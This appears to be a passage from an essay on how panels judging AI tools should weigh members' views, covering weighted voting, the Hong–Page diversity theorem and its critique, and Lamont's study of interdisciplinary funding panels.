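A small calculation shows the cost. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, so voting helps. If one is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and the group would do better to follow its best member. The ideal weight for a member who is right with probability *p* is

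log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, this gives 2.20 for the strongest member and 0.41 for each of the others, so the others can't outvote the strongest even together. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* describes the same pattern in experiments, where equal weights work best among people of similar ability and relying on the most able few works better when abilities vary a lot.

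No panel knows these probabilities, and they change with the question. The evaluator's view deserves the most weight on whether the test scans leaked into the training set, and the radiologist's on how much harm a false alarm does. A fixed ranking of members would be wrong about half the time in a panel like this, so it makes more sense to set the weights separately for each question.

Group performance also depends on how members express confidence. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes experiments in which pairs of very unequal ability did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The loss disappeared when the partners reported their confidence through a non-verbal system the researchers supplied instead of talking freely. But pairs of similar ability gained less from that system than from conversation. A panel could reasonably discuss the facts openly,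 then have members rate their confidence in writing.

### When different problem solvers beat the best ones

Advocates of mixed panels sometimes cite a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who summarised it as diversity trumping ability. It concerns a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is best. Each problem solver starts from some solution and moves to better ones until they can't find any more. In a group, each person takes over where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

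The theorem has three main conditions:

- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point
- wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver in the available pool can improve on it
- one type of solver has the highest average score

Under these conditions, if one draws enough solvers at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, there is a group size at which a random group does better than a group of the individually best solvers.

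An example shows why. Suppose four plans for using the scan tool are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. An engineer can improve either of the two worst plans to the one worth 2, but no further. A manager can improve the plan worth 2 to the one worth 3, but can't improve the two worst. If each plan is equally likely to be the starting point, the engineer averages 2.25 points and the manager 1.75. Two such engineers still average 2.25, because the second can't improve the plan the first ends with. An engineer and a manager together always reach 3.

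The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem as trivial in 2014. In a large enough random draw, the "best" group is made up entirely of copies of the single best solver, so it can do no more than that solver alone. The random group is large enough to include every useful type, and the second condition guarantees that its members together never get stuck. The conclusion is therefore largely built into the assumptions. She is right about that, and real experts, unlike the solvers in the "best" group, are not identical copies of one another.

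The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better and recognises an improvement as soon as a colleague offers it. In the hidden-profile experiments, that assumption often failed. So the theorem can support the modest claim that a second engineer with the same training and habits may add less to a panel than a competent person who gets stuck in different places. It doesn't support choosing members at random, or choosing them for variety without checking that they know something relevant.

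### How funding panels judge across disciplines

For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied real panels of specialists from different fields. She interviewed people who served on American panels that awarded fellowships and grants in the social sciences and humanities, and observed some of their meetings.

The members usually deferred to whoever worked closest to the subject of a proposal. They also expected one another to judge each proposal by the standards of its own field, so an economist was not supposed to mark down a historian for having no formal model. These customs kept meetings civil and helped members to see the outcome as fair. They are nearly the opposite of the equality bias, perhaps because academics can easily see what their colleagues specialise in, while the pairs in the laboratory had no similar sign of each other's expertise.

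The disciplines had different ideas of quality. Historians largely agreed on what made good history. Economists tended to think that quality was fairly clear and that competent people would recognise it. Literary scholars were much less sure that they shared any standard. A panel member could therefore take hesitation from someone in another field as a sign of a weak proposal, when it only reflected how people in that field talk.

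Deference works well if the question belongs to one field and the specialist is right. It lets mistakes stand when the specialist is wrong, as the virologists were about how many beginners would complete the laboratory work without AI. A superforecaster on a panel with them might have had a better estimate but deferred to theirs. Deference also fails when a question requires knowledge from more than one field. If the engineer left scanners to the manager, who in turn left software to the engineer, nobody would connect the two.

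AI panels probably disagree more sharply about evidence than Lamont's did. An evaluator may reasonably accept a test that a colleague has repeated on the current model, while a doctor may reasonably want a randomised trial, even one that used a two-year-old model. Lamont's panels could judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline, but the question of whether hospitals should use an AI tool doesn't belong to any one discipline. Members of an AI panel would have to agree in advance what evidence would change their minds, preferably before they know which side it favours.

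Lamont studied how panels reach decisions but didn't compare how funded and rejected projects turned out, so her work can't show that deference produces good choices. It does suggest a simple safeguard, in which one member from outside the relevant field questions the specialist on each important claim. The specialist could still have the last word, but would have to explain the claim to someone who doesn't already accept it.
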